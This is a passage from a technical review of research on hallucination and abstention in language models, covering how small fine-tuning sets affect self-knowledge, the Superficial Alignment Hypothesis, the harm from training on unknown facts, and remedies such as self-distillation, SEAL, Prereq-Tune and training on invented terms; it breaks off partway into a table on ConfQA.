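So this signal mostly tracks whether a name is familiar, not whether the model can recall a particular fact. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also notes that the recognition mechanism seems to be separate from the one that retrieves facts. Ferrando and colleagues did find another component, in a small Gemma chat model, that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but its AUROC was only 73%. (A later section covers a similar uncertainty direction in the HypoTermInstruct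 models.) The evidence from Haiku is also limited, since Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to manipulate the components strongly to get interesting effects, and activating the ones for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question.

### The LIMA claim and what became of it

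*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that a small dataset can bring out what a model has already learned. The researchers trained a base model, LLaMA 65B, on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and guides and wrote most of the rest themselves. Human raters then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, and they tended to prefer LIMA to a model trained on 52,000 examples. In a separate test with a smaller model, 16 times as much data did not improve the responses. Adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%.

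Zhou and colleagues explained this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use when interacting with users.

Their tests relied on judgments of which response was better, which can miss whether a response is correct. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%, yet a judge model rated the LIMA copy's answers better 84% of the time. When they trained models on increasing amounts of data, from 100 examples to as many as 10,000, formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but accuracy kept rising roughly as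 a power law, in which each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor.

Later work has mostly kept this division between form and skill. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that shallow changes to how a model picks its words were enough to make it safer and less toxic, but left a gap in school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small Olmo model learned the form of an answer from minimal SFT and then improved its reasoning during RL.

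The claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining is also too strong. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. They found that post-training made the model better at absorbing and using such facts, but they had to supply the facts. Before they did, the base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and a copy trained on multi-step questions answered 32%, although its training contained no newer information. That increase must come from better use of old knowledge or from better guessing.

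In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable by looking for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use a model's weights without counting them towards its length, but any training data, added weights or prompts do count. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. A base model's best performance could require megabytes or gigabytes, while a post-trained model reached the same level with a program several orders of magnitude shorter. This is encouraging for small targeted fine-tunes, which usually start from a post-trained model, whereas LIMA started from a base model. However, the tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and abstention may behave differently.

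Abstention involves both form and skill. A hundred examples may well be enough to teach a model the format of writing "I don't know", but more data may keep improving its skill at choosing which questions to write it on. A developer who only counts abstentions could therefore see the number level off early and conclude that more data is pointless, even though the model is still bad at choosing when to abstain.

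### How performance grows with the number of examples

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, measured such a curve for confidence. They used LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat versions of all three, which are now of historical interest only. Each model answered questions from 16 public datasets, and each answer was labeled right or wrong. The researchers then used LoRA to train the model to estimate the probability that a proposed answer to a question was correct. They tested these estimates on MMLU with the answer options removed.

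They varied the training set from 200 examples to about 20,000. Around 1,000 were enough to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model whether its answer was true, and worked almost as well as 20,000. More data kept helping, but the gains slowed after about 5,000. Adding a penalty for KL divergence cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 29.9 points to 10.8 but barely changed AUROC.

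Kapoor and colleagues' result is good evidence that a model can learn to estimate confidence from little data, but not yet evidence about abstention. They used separate weights for answering and for estimating confidence, so the answers did not change. The estimator also receives the proposed answer and can check it, whereas a model that abstains must decide before writing an answer.

Ni and colleagues worked on this second problem, predicting from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They first trained the model to predict its own agreement score on all 567,647 questions. Their main result is that, after this stage, 1,000 correctness labels are enough to get about 98% of the performance of more than 560,000. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC, in percent, on two of the five datasets that supplied training questions and on all five together.

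| Method | TriviaQA | ParaRel | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 answers, no training | 90.2 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Trained on agreement only | 86.2 | 62.1 | 71.2 |
| Trained on 1,000 correctness labels only | 68.8 | 78.6 | 73.4 |
| Trained on agreement, then 1,000 labels | 87.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 |
| Trained on all correctness labels | 89.0 | 88.1 | 86.2 |

Training on the 1,000 labels alone does no better overall than the untrained method of asking 20 times. The 98% figure slightly overstates the result, because a useless predictor scores 50. The two-stage method gets 95% of the available improvement above 50, and the 1,000 labels alone get 65%.

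The first stage takes little human labour because it needs no correct answers, but the model has to write about 12 million answers, at 21 per question. Two extra answers per question worked just as well as 20, which would cut the total to 1.7 million. Using fewer questions in the first stage gave worse results, though the benefit of adding questions gradually diminished.

Larger models may need fewer labels. Qwen2.5-32B reached 79.3 with 1,000 labels alone and 87.0 with all of them, a shortfall of 7.6 points, compared with 12.8 for the 7B model. These are only two models from one family, but the result fits the idea that a more capable model has a clearer signal to connect.

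Kapoor and colleagues' curve looks more favourable to small datasets than this one, probably because checking a proposed answer is easier than predicting whether the model will answer correctly. Their curve also stops at 20,000 examples.

### Does the model follow the signal or the wording of the question?

A model can predict its own errors fairly well without using any internal signal. For example, a model that is good at science and bad at history can express doubt about every history question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that many published methods rely heavily on such shortcuts. To estimate how much, they work out how well a predictor could do using only information about the question, and subtract that from its total performance. The remainder depends on the particular model.

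Their criticism also applies to some of the early evidence that models know their limits. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether 20 models could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and reported some self-knowledge, though much less than people have. But as Seo and colleagues point out, a question such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable however much a model knows about mountains, so recognising this takes reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

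ParaRel, the dataset in the third column of the table, has the same weakness. Its questions come from templates, and Seo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B got nearly all of them right in some domains and nearly all wrong in others. With Qwen, agreement between answers is a poor predictor of correctness on ParaRel, yet 1,000 labels are enough to reach 78.6. On TriviaQA, where agreement is a strong predictor, the same labels reach only 68.8. Most likely, the model mainly learns from the ParaRel labels which kinds of question it gets wrong, which would help on similar questions but might not carry over to others. On MMLU, which has a quite different format, the two-stage method did better than training on correctness labels alone, even with all 560,000 labels. This suggests that the model learns something more general from training on its own agreement.

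Kapoor and colleagues tested for shortcuts by replacing the answers in their training data with wrong ones while keeping the original labels. The labels then had no connection to the answers, so the model could only learn which questions tend to be answered wrongly. It still did surprisingly well, which suggests that shortcuts explain part of the result, but it did much worse than a model trained on the real answers.

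The rest may not be self-knowledge either. Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 itself did, presumably because Mistral knew more of the answers. By contrast, *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models can learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data can. But predicting a model's behaviour is different from predicting whether its answers will be right.

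The best test so far is to give a model new knowledge and check whether its confidence changes to match. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models a question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answer. They then trained the models by making many randomly altered copies of the weights, scoring each copy, and moving the weights towards the higher-scoring ones. A "yes" earned 2 points if the model's answer was right and none if it was wrong. A "no" earned 1 point either way, so a model could not gain by answering wrongly on purpose and then saying it didn't know.

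Before training, Qwen2.5-3B answered "yes" for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, calculated from the paper's figures. After training, it answered "yes" for 71% and 31%, so the gap grew from 8 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, a leading model of late 2025, answered "yes" for 95% and 77%. Most of the improvement came from a small share of the weight changes, as one would expect if training mainly strengthened an existing connection.

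To rule out familiarity as an explanation, Park and colleagues first taught a model facts from invented texts, whose topics could not have been familiar from pretraining. They then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia. The model also became better at judging what it knew of the invented facts, although the self-knowledge training did not include them. However, some of the questions may still have looked easier than others, and training on the invented texts also makes the names in them familiar.

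A stricter experiment would separate familiarity with a name from knowledge of the fact. A researcher could invent 1,500 people and divide them at random into three groups. The model would learn the birthplaces of the first group, an equal number of other facts about the second, and nothing about the third. The researcher would confirm that the model can recall the birthplaces it was taught, then use only questions about real people to train it to abstain. Finally, the researcher would ask the model where each invented person was born.

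| What abstention follows | Birthplace taught | Only other facts taught | Never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| How unusual the name looks | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |
| Whether the name is familiar | Answers correctly | Invents a birthplace | Abstains |
| Whether the model can recall the fact | Answers correctly | Abstains | Abstains |

Because the groups are random, the names look equally unusual in all three, and the wording of the questions doesn't distinguish them either. Real results would probably be a mixture, so the researcher should compare abstention rates across the groups before and after the abstention training. If the trained model often invents birthplaces for the second group, it has the same problem Haiku had with Karpathy. The developer could then add training questions about obscure details of famous people, where the name is familiar but the model doesn't know the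 answer.

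## When does fine-tuning on a small set make hallucination worse?

Fine-tuning a model on several thousand questions with correct answers can make it hallucinate more if the answers contain facts it doesn't already know. While it learns those facts, the model can start giving wrong answers to other questions that it used to get right.

The main evidence comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model from 2023, on short questions about people, places, companies and works of art. Before training, they had to find out which answers the model already knew.

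### Sorting facts into known and unknown

A base model needs to see the format of a question and answer, so each prompt began with four solved examples of the same type. The choice of examples can change the answer, so Gekhman and colleagues used ten different sets of four. For each set they took the model's most probable answer, and then 16 more answers with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions into four groups:

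| Group | Most probable answer (10 prompts) | Random answers (160) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? |

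About a third of the questions were unknown. The label seems accurate, because even after fine-tuning on other questions, the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

### Learning the unknown facts does the damage

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts. They trained the model for 50 passes through each set, far more than usual, to see what happened at every stage. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples were harmless, and removing them made almost no difference.

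After 50 passes the model could reproduce every training answer, and the unknown examples had become very harmful. The more of them a training set contained, the worse the model did on other questions. Without them, the extra passes lowered accuracy very little. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for models trained on a single group of facts. "Best" is the checkpoint that scored highest on a separate development set.

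| Training facts | All test questions, best | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

In the bottom row, overall accuracy falls from 37.5% to 25.8%. This training doesn't teach the model to abstain, so when it stops answering a question correctly, it nearly always gives a wrong answer instead, and the error rate rises from about 62% to 74%. The model now misses more than four in ten of the questions it had answered correctly under every prompt.

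A simple formula fits the test accuracy at all stages of training quite well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and u is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points. For types of question that did not appear in training, the coefficients shrink to 3.2 and −3.0. So learning where some towns are can cause errors about who founded a company, but the effect is less than half as large as it is for question types that were in training.

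Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions and changing their answers to "I don't know". They trained for 50 passes on a set in which half the questions were known and half unknown. With the original answers, the model got 39% of test questions right and 61% wrong. Changing the answers lowered these figures to 34% and 21%, and the model abstained on 44%. Longer training also no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

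All of this evidence comes from one model, and few developers would train for 50 passes. Fine-tuning for only two or three would leave most unknown facts unlearned, which should limit the harm.

### Does the model learn to guess, or does it forget?

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that the errors come mostly from forgetting. They count only wrong answers to questions the model answered correctly before training, so each error is a capability regression as well as a hallucination.

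In a repeat of the experiment, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Its accuracy on other highly known facts rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the unknown facts were left out, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, losing 11 or 12 points compared with training on known facts only.

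Three causes are plausible: the model may learn to guess, it may run out of room for facts, or the new facts may interfere with similar old ones. To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes instead of names. If guessing or lack of room were the cause, training on either kind should increase hallucination by a similar amount.

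The model forgot more about real places when the invented places it was trained on had realistic names than when they were named with codes. After training on a million invented places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points from its peak, compared with about 4 points after a million places named with codes. A test with 10,000 places also included names in which one or two pieces came from codes. The more the model's internal representation of the invented names resembled that of real cities, the more it forgot, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for the most realistic names.

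Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for each answer. One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The brackets ⟨ , ⟩ are inner products, which are large when two vectors point in similar directions. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. A code has little in common with Milan, so the last factor is small. The model forgets Milan's country once these pushes add up to more than the lead that "Italy" had over the next-best answer. Facts with a small lead should go first, and they do: accuracy on "maybe known"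 facts fell from 64% to 43%.

This is strong evidence that interference causes forgetting, but weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because the test covered only questions the model knew. A model that had learned to guess would do so mainly on questions it didn't know. It might also learn to guess about codes but not about ordinary names. Both effects could well occur together. The "I don't know" experiment fits either explanation, since training on those answers teaches the model neither new facts nor a habit of guessing.

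### Self-distillation

If interference is the problem, a developer can try to hold the model's old predictions in place while it learns. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the format. They freeze a copy of this model as a "teacher" and continue training on all the facts with the loss

SFT loss + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model)

This is self-distillation, because the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. The KL penalty uses only the training examples, so the method doesn't need the pretraining data. The penalty works mainly through the teacher's most probable tokens. Applying it to the top 76 worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, and applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

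The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percent, on the new facts in the training set and on old facts outside it.

| Training | New facts | Old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| SFT of the attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8 |

Self-distillation cuts the drop from the 93% peak from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learns nearly all the new facts. LoRA, which many developers use in the hope of limiting side effects, helps much less. Another option is to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and to freeze the rest. The model then learns the format but almost none of the new facts, which is ideal if the developer never wanted to teach them. (The appendix on the larger models describes training all the attention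 layers as insufficient, which contradicts the paper's own table for the small one.)

Ordinary training data mixes facts in with everything else, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They tested it on 229 facts it had known well. It scored about 82% before training, and ended at 79.5% with ordinary SFT, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. These differences are less certain than the ones above, because the drop from 82% to 79.5% is only six questions and the gap between ordinary SFT and self-distillation is 13. Ordinary SFT also reached 86.9% after three passes before declining, so stopping early would have worked about as well as the other two methods.

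The only general benchmark in this experiment is AlpacaEval, with 200 instructions. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's responses to reference answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary SFT and 47.2% for attention-only training. The same untrained model scored anywhere from 37.8% to 39.8% on repeated runs, so self-distillation and ordinary SFT are about equal. This leaves open whether self-distillation protects mathematics or code. (A later section covers general forgetting and its remedies.)

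### Letting the model reject a training answer

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, leave the unknown facts in the training data and change what the model has to do with them. Their method, SEAL, adds a special rejection token to the vocabulary. Whenever the correct next token is not the model's favourite, part of the training target moves to the rejection token. The share is

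α = 0.5 × (1 − p(correct) / p(favourite))

If the model assigns 10% probability to the correct token and 40% to its top-ranked token, then α, the share of the training target given to the rejection token, is 0.375. The correct token gets the remaining 62.5%. An extra penalty discourages rejection when the top-ranked token is already correct. The trained model never outputs the rejection token when it answers questions. The program compares eight candidate answers as they are generated and lowers the scores of those where the rejection token had a high probability.

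Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and two Mistral models for three passes, on 10,000 short questions in one experiment and 2,000 long answers in another. Both sets mixed known and unknown facts. On four short-answer tests, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy was 36.7% before training, 35.2% after ordinary SFT and 38.6% after SEAL. Even three passes of SFT can therefore do some harm, although this comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from the unknown facts. Nearly half of SEAL's advantage over SFT came from its slower way of choosing answers, and the rest came from training.

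Fine-tuning hurt long answers much more. The FActScore of Llama's biographies fell from 33.1% to 25.0% with ordinary SFT and to 29.8% with SEAL, and the average number of correct claims fell from 29.3 to 13.9 with SFT and to 17.7 with SEAL. For all three models, SEAL did better than SFT on the long-answer tests, but always worse than the model before fine-tuning.

To test general skills, Huang and colleagues trained separate models on a general instruction dataset and evaluated them on AlpacaEval and IFEval. SEAL scored within 0.7 points of ordinary SFT on both. This suggests that SEAL does little more harm than SFT, but a comparison with SFT can't show whether training preserved the original model's skills.

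### Teaching the facts separately

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prereq-Tune, a method that separates learning facts from learning how to answer. It trains two LoRA adapters on the same model, one after the other.

1. A "knowledge" LoRA learns the facts that the training answers will need, each in about 15 different wordings.
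2. The researchers freeze it and train a "skill" LoRA on the actual task. The combined model now knows every fact in the training answers, so it has no reason to learn to make things up.
3. They remove the knowledge LoRA and keep the skill LoRA, which should now draw on what the original model knows.

The facts don't have to be true. For biographies, Liu and colleagues used 397 invented people, each with five different sets of facts. For each set, they trained two knowledge LoRAs, one on single statements and one on short passages. The correct biography of a person depended on which set of facts the knowledge LoRA held, so the skill LoRA could only produce it by using the model's stored knowledge.

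After Llama 3 8B was trained on invented biographies with the knowledge LoRA, 45.3% of the claims in its biographies of real people were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary SFT on real biographies. The biographies also became shorter, from 20.8 claims to 16.0. The number of correct claims stayed at roughly 7 while the number of wrong ones fell from about 14 to 9, so the model mostly left out false claims. Training on the same invented biographies without the knowledge LoRA reduced accuracy to 15.4%, which shows how harmful unfamiliar facts can be in long answers.

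The gains on short questions were much smaller. On PopQA, which asks about people and works that are often obscure, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.9%, and this required training on 20,000 invented entities as well as real data. When trained to abstain, the model still declined 34% of the questions it knew, compared with 36% under a standard method. The main experiments covered biographies, medical summaries and two sets of factual questions, so they provide no evidence about mathematics, code or following instructions.

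### Lowering confidence in doubtful facts

*PRISM* (not the tool-calling study of the same name mentioned earlier) is a 2026 method from Tencent. It starts from ordinary chat data in which each response comes with labels for its factual claims and a score for how risky each sentence is. A sentence that depends on a risky one inherits its risk. The loss is

SFT loss + λ · (average of α · −log(1 − p))

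where p is the probability of the training answer's next token. The weight α is higher for riskier claims and zero outside factual claims. It is also zero unless the token is already the model's favourite and would remain so after the correction. The model therefore still learns the response but becomes less certain of its doubtful parts.

The Tencent researchers trained three base models and tested all of them on four general benchmarks, which is unusual in this literature. The table compares average scores after ordinary SFT and after PRISM.

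| Model | Factual tests, SFT | Factual tests, PRISM | General tests, SFT | General tests, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 75.7 | 73.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 72.9 | 47.3 | 48.0 |

Every average rose, but some individual scores fell. Llama's MMLU score fell from 50.7 to 47.7, which would be too large a drop for chance on the full test, and its IFEval score fell from 45.8 to 43.1. Higher scores in mathematics and coding offset these losses. For Qwen3-8B, the whole improvement in the general average came from IFEval, where ordinary SFT scored 45.7 and the other three methods all scored about 61. That looks more like an unlucky SFT run than a benefit of PRISM. IFEval scores were also erratic on Qwen3-4B, going from 53.4 to 63.4 to 51.8 as λ increased from 0.01 to 0.1 to 0.5.

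The factual tests also differ from the others in this section because a gain on them is mostly a reduction in intrinsic hallucination. The model was given retrieved passages when it answered the questions, and another test checked its output against a reference text.

The same experiments include an independent test of SEAL that omitted the search over eight candidates. SEAL's factual average was 2.1 points higher than ordinary SFT's on Qwen3-8B, 1.1 points lower on Qwen3-4B and the same on Llama. Its benefits may therefore depend a good deal on the model and on the method used to select answers.

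### Fine-tuning on a specialised domain

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own documents to teach it about their products, so they deliberately train it on facts it doesn't know. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 chat model, and 1,260 questions and answers about a software library, training the model with LoRA for four passes.

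The test questions were very similar to the training questions, yet the model got 18% wrong. It gave a plain correct answer to 44% and a correct answer with unrequested details to 38%. Its answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. GPT-4 graded them against the reference answers alone, so it had no good way to check whether the extra details were true. Porwal and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to recall and reason about the new material remained limited. This fits with how slowly PaLM 2 learned unknown facts. The result shows that a small fine-tune is an unreliable way to add facts, but not that the training damaged what the model already knew.

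Specialised models can also do worse than general ones in their own field. In a 2025 medical comparison, the median rate of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. The study compared different models rather than the same models before and after medical training, so it can't show whether that training caused the gap. A general model may do better because it is larger or newer, had better pretraining, or went through more post-training of other kinds. A controlled test would compare medical and generic fine-tunes of the same model. The 2025 results are still useful to a hospital choosing between finished products.

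### Choosing the examples

In practice, developers should train the model on answers it can already give. If it can't answer a question, they should remove the question or, to teach abstention, change the answer to "I don't know". If the model must learn new facts, self-distillation is the best-supported way to protect the old ones.

Training only on the facts the model knows best would be a mistake. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on "maybe known" facts gave the highest overall accuracy. It raised accuracy on other "maybe known" facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones, with almost no loss of accuracy on other kinds of facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on highly known facts reduced accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to 4 or 5%.

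The rule is harder to apply to long answers, which can contain dozens of facts. Researchers often use the popularity of a Wikipedia page as a rough guide to whether a model knows its subject, but a popular page can still contain many details the model never learned. When Liu and colleagues kept only popular subjects, the accuracy of biographies rose from 32.7% to 41.2%, but the accuracy of medical summaries fell from 69.9% to 65.9%.

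Popularity is also the same for every model, so it can't reflect differences in their knowledge. About 8% of questions about capitals from one public dataset were unknown to PaLM 2-S, compared with 36% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two teams used slightly different prompts and samples, but probably more than a quarter of the capitals known to PaLM would be unknown to Qwen. Fine-tuning Qwen on the set known to PaLM would therefore teach it new facts, which can make hallucination worse. Fine-tuning PaLM on "I don't know" examples made for Qwen would teach it to decline questions it can answer.

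A developer therefore has to sort the facts again for each model. At 170 answers per question, sorting 5,000 questions means generating 850,000 short answers. Using fewer prompts takes less compute, but Gekhman and colleagues found that it misclassifies more known facts as unknown. Automatic grading also adds some errors. Of 100 answers that their exact-match check marked wrong, ten were paraphrases of the correct answer or answers at a different level of detail.

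## What happens when a model is trained on examples of admitting ignorance?

Abstention training doesn't always require sorting facts by whether each new model knows them. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) trains models on terms that don't exist, since no model can know anything about them. Other researchers train a model to abstain on questions it gets wrong. Both methods make the model abstain more, but it usually also declines some questions it could have answered. Few studies test whether the model abstains on other kinds of questions that have no good answer.

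### Training on invented terms

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel built a dataset called HypoTermInstruct around 676 invented terms. They looked for every invented term in three search engines and a large public collection of pretraining text, and dropped any they found. A language model wrote questions that combine the invented terms with real ones, such as how bad publicity affects a company's reputation in the midst of an "information cascade flux". In this example, the real term is "publicity". Three large models then wrote the training answers, in which they explain the real term and admit to having no information about the invented one. The dataset also contains ordinary questions about real terms.

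The experiment is unusually well controlled. The control mix has 68,856 examples from seven public instruction datasets. The test mix is the same size, but examples from HypoTermInstruct replace 8,961 of them (13%). The researchers used LoRA to train the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on both mixes, using 100 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings for each model. This gave 400 pairs of runs that differ only in their data. The table shows the median difference within pairs, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant loss.

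| Model | Invented terms | FActScore | MMLU | IFEval, by prompt | IFEval, by instruction | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −0.28* | −0.36* | −1.87* |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26* | −0.46 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35* | 0.00 | +0.54 | −2.29* |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | +0.55 | +0.30 | −0.46 |

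An answer passes the invented-term test if it mentions both terms, admits that the invented one is unknown and doesn't deny that the real one exists. Gemma improved by about 25 points and Llama by about 1 point or less. The test's terms and topics were new to the models, but a language model wrote the questions from the same template as the training questions, so a model may score well partly because it has learned to recognize such questions. FActScore, which uses biographies of real people, is a better guide to hallucination in general, and it rose by less than 1 point.

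The losses are also small, except in safety. Both base models lost about 2 points there, while the chat versions, which had already had safety training, lost about half a point. HypoTermInstruct has no examples of refusing harmful requests, and Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that it teaches a model to be as helpful as possible whenever it is confident.

All these differences are relative to the same model trained on generic data, so they can't show what an untouched chat model would lose from this training.

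The medians probably also understate how much the training can help or harm a model. The learning rates ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ on a logarithmic scale, so about half were below 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA. Some of these runs may have barely changed the model. In the pair with the largest MMLU difference, the Gemma chat model scored 48.2% with generic data and 32.2% with HypoTermInstruct. In one of its wrong answers, it correctly reasoned that a program can be expressed as binary code, then rejected the option that stated this. A developer who trains only one model needs to check that model, because its results could be far from the median over 100 runs.

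### What changed inside the models

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel looked for the cause with three methods, including the logit lens, which shows what word a model would write next if it stopped at a given layer. Partway through a biography of the singer Liam Payne, both versions of Llama leaned towards "actor" shortly before the last layer. The control model then became more confident in "actor", while the HypoTermInstruct model switched to "musician". A similar late change may explain some of the MMLU losses. On one law question, both versions of Gemma leaned towards a wrong "yes", and only the control model corrected this in the last layer. The researchers treat these cases as illustrations because a few examples can't establish how the models work in general.

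The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. After fine-tuning, a classifier could distinguish real from invented terms more accurately, especially in the later layers. The direction in the activity that separated these terms was almost perpendicular to the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and to the one that separates easy from hard questions, with average cosines of about 0.02 or less. The researchers conclude that a model can learn to admit ignorance without losing knowledge or its ability to recognise harmful requests.

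The cosines are weak evidence for this, because two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activity typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The result could also mean that the model mainly learned to recognise invented terms. If the new direction tracked what the model knows, it would probably be related to whether a question is easy or hard, and it isn't. This interpretation would also explain why FActScore rose so little.

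Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also compared the LoRA weights. In Gemma, the test and control versions differed mostly in the attention layers' output projections. In Llama, the differences were almost everywhere. They propose that Llama's changes used up much of the limited capacity of its LoRA matrices, leaving less for following instructions. This is plausible but rests on two models. If it is right, the losses in instruction following should shrink at higher LoRA ranks. Their runs could test this, since the ranks varied from 4 to 64.

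### Training on the model's own mistakes

The older approach is to ask the model a set of questions and teach it to express doubt about the ones it gets wrong. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question once. In the main version of their method, every training example includes the correct answer, followed by a question about whether the model is sure. The model learns to continue with "I am sure" if its original answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A second version replaces the answers to the missed questions with phrases such as "It is impossible to know". A third version sorts the questions without using correct answers. For this version, they asked the model each question ten times and marked the half with the least consistent answers as unsure.

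The replacement version avoids the main version's drawback of training the model on facts it doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues tested it on now outdated LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters, using 5,575 questions from the templated dataset ParaRel. LLaMA 13B originally got 41.5% of the test questions right and nearly all the rest wrong. After training, it attempted only 44% of them and got 87% of those right, which works out to 38% right, 6% wrong and 56% abstained. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, it got 67% right and 33% wrong. *R-Tuning* does not compare performance on unrelated skills before and after training.

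Researchers at Meta developed the idea further in *ConfQA* (2025), using Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. They trained it for one pass on 3,000 questions about single facts from DBpedia, a public database. A third of the questions were about popular subjects, a third about less popular ones and a third about obscure ones. The model learned to give the correct answer to questions it had answered correctly before, and to write "I am unsure about the answer" for the rest. The training prompts also told it to answer only if it was confident.

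The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, with and without this instruction at test time. The model abstained on the rest.

| Test | Original, right / wrong | Original with instruction | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
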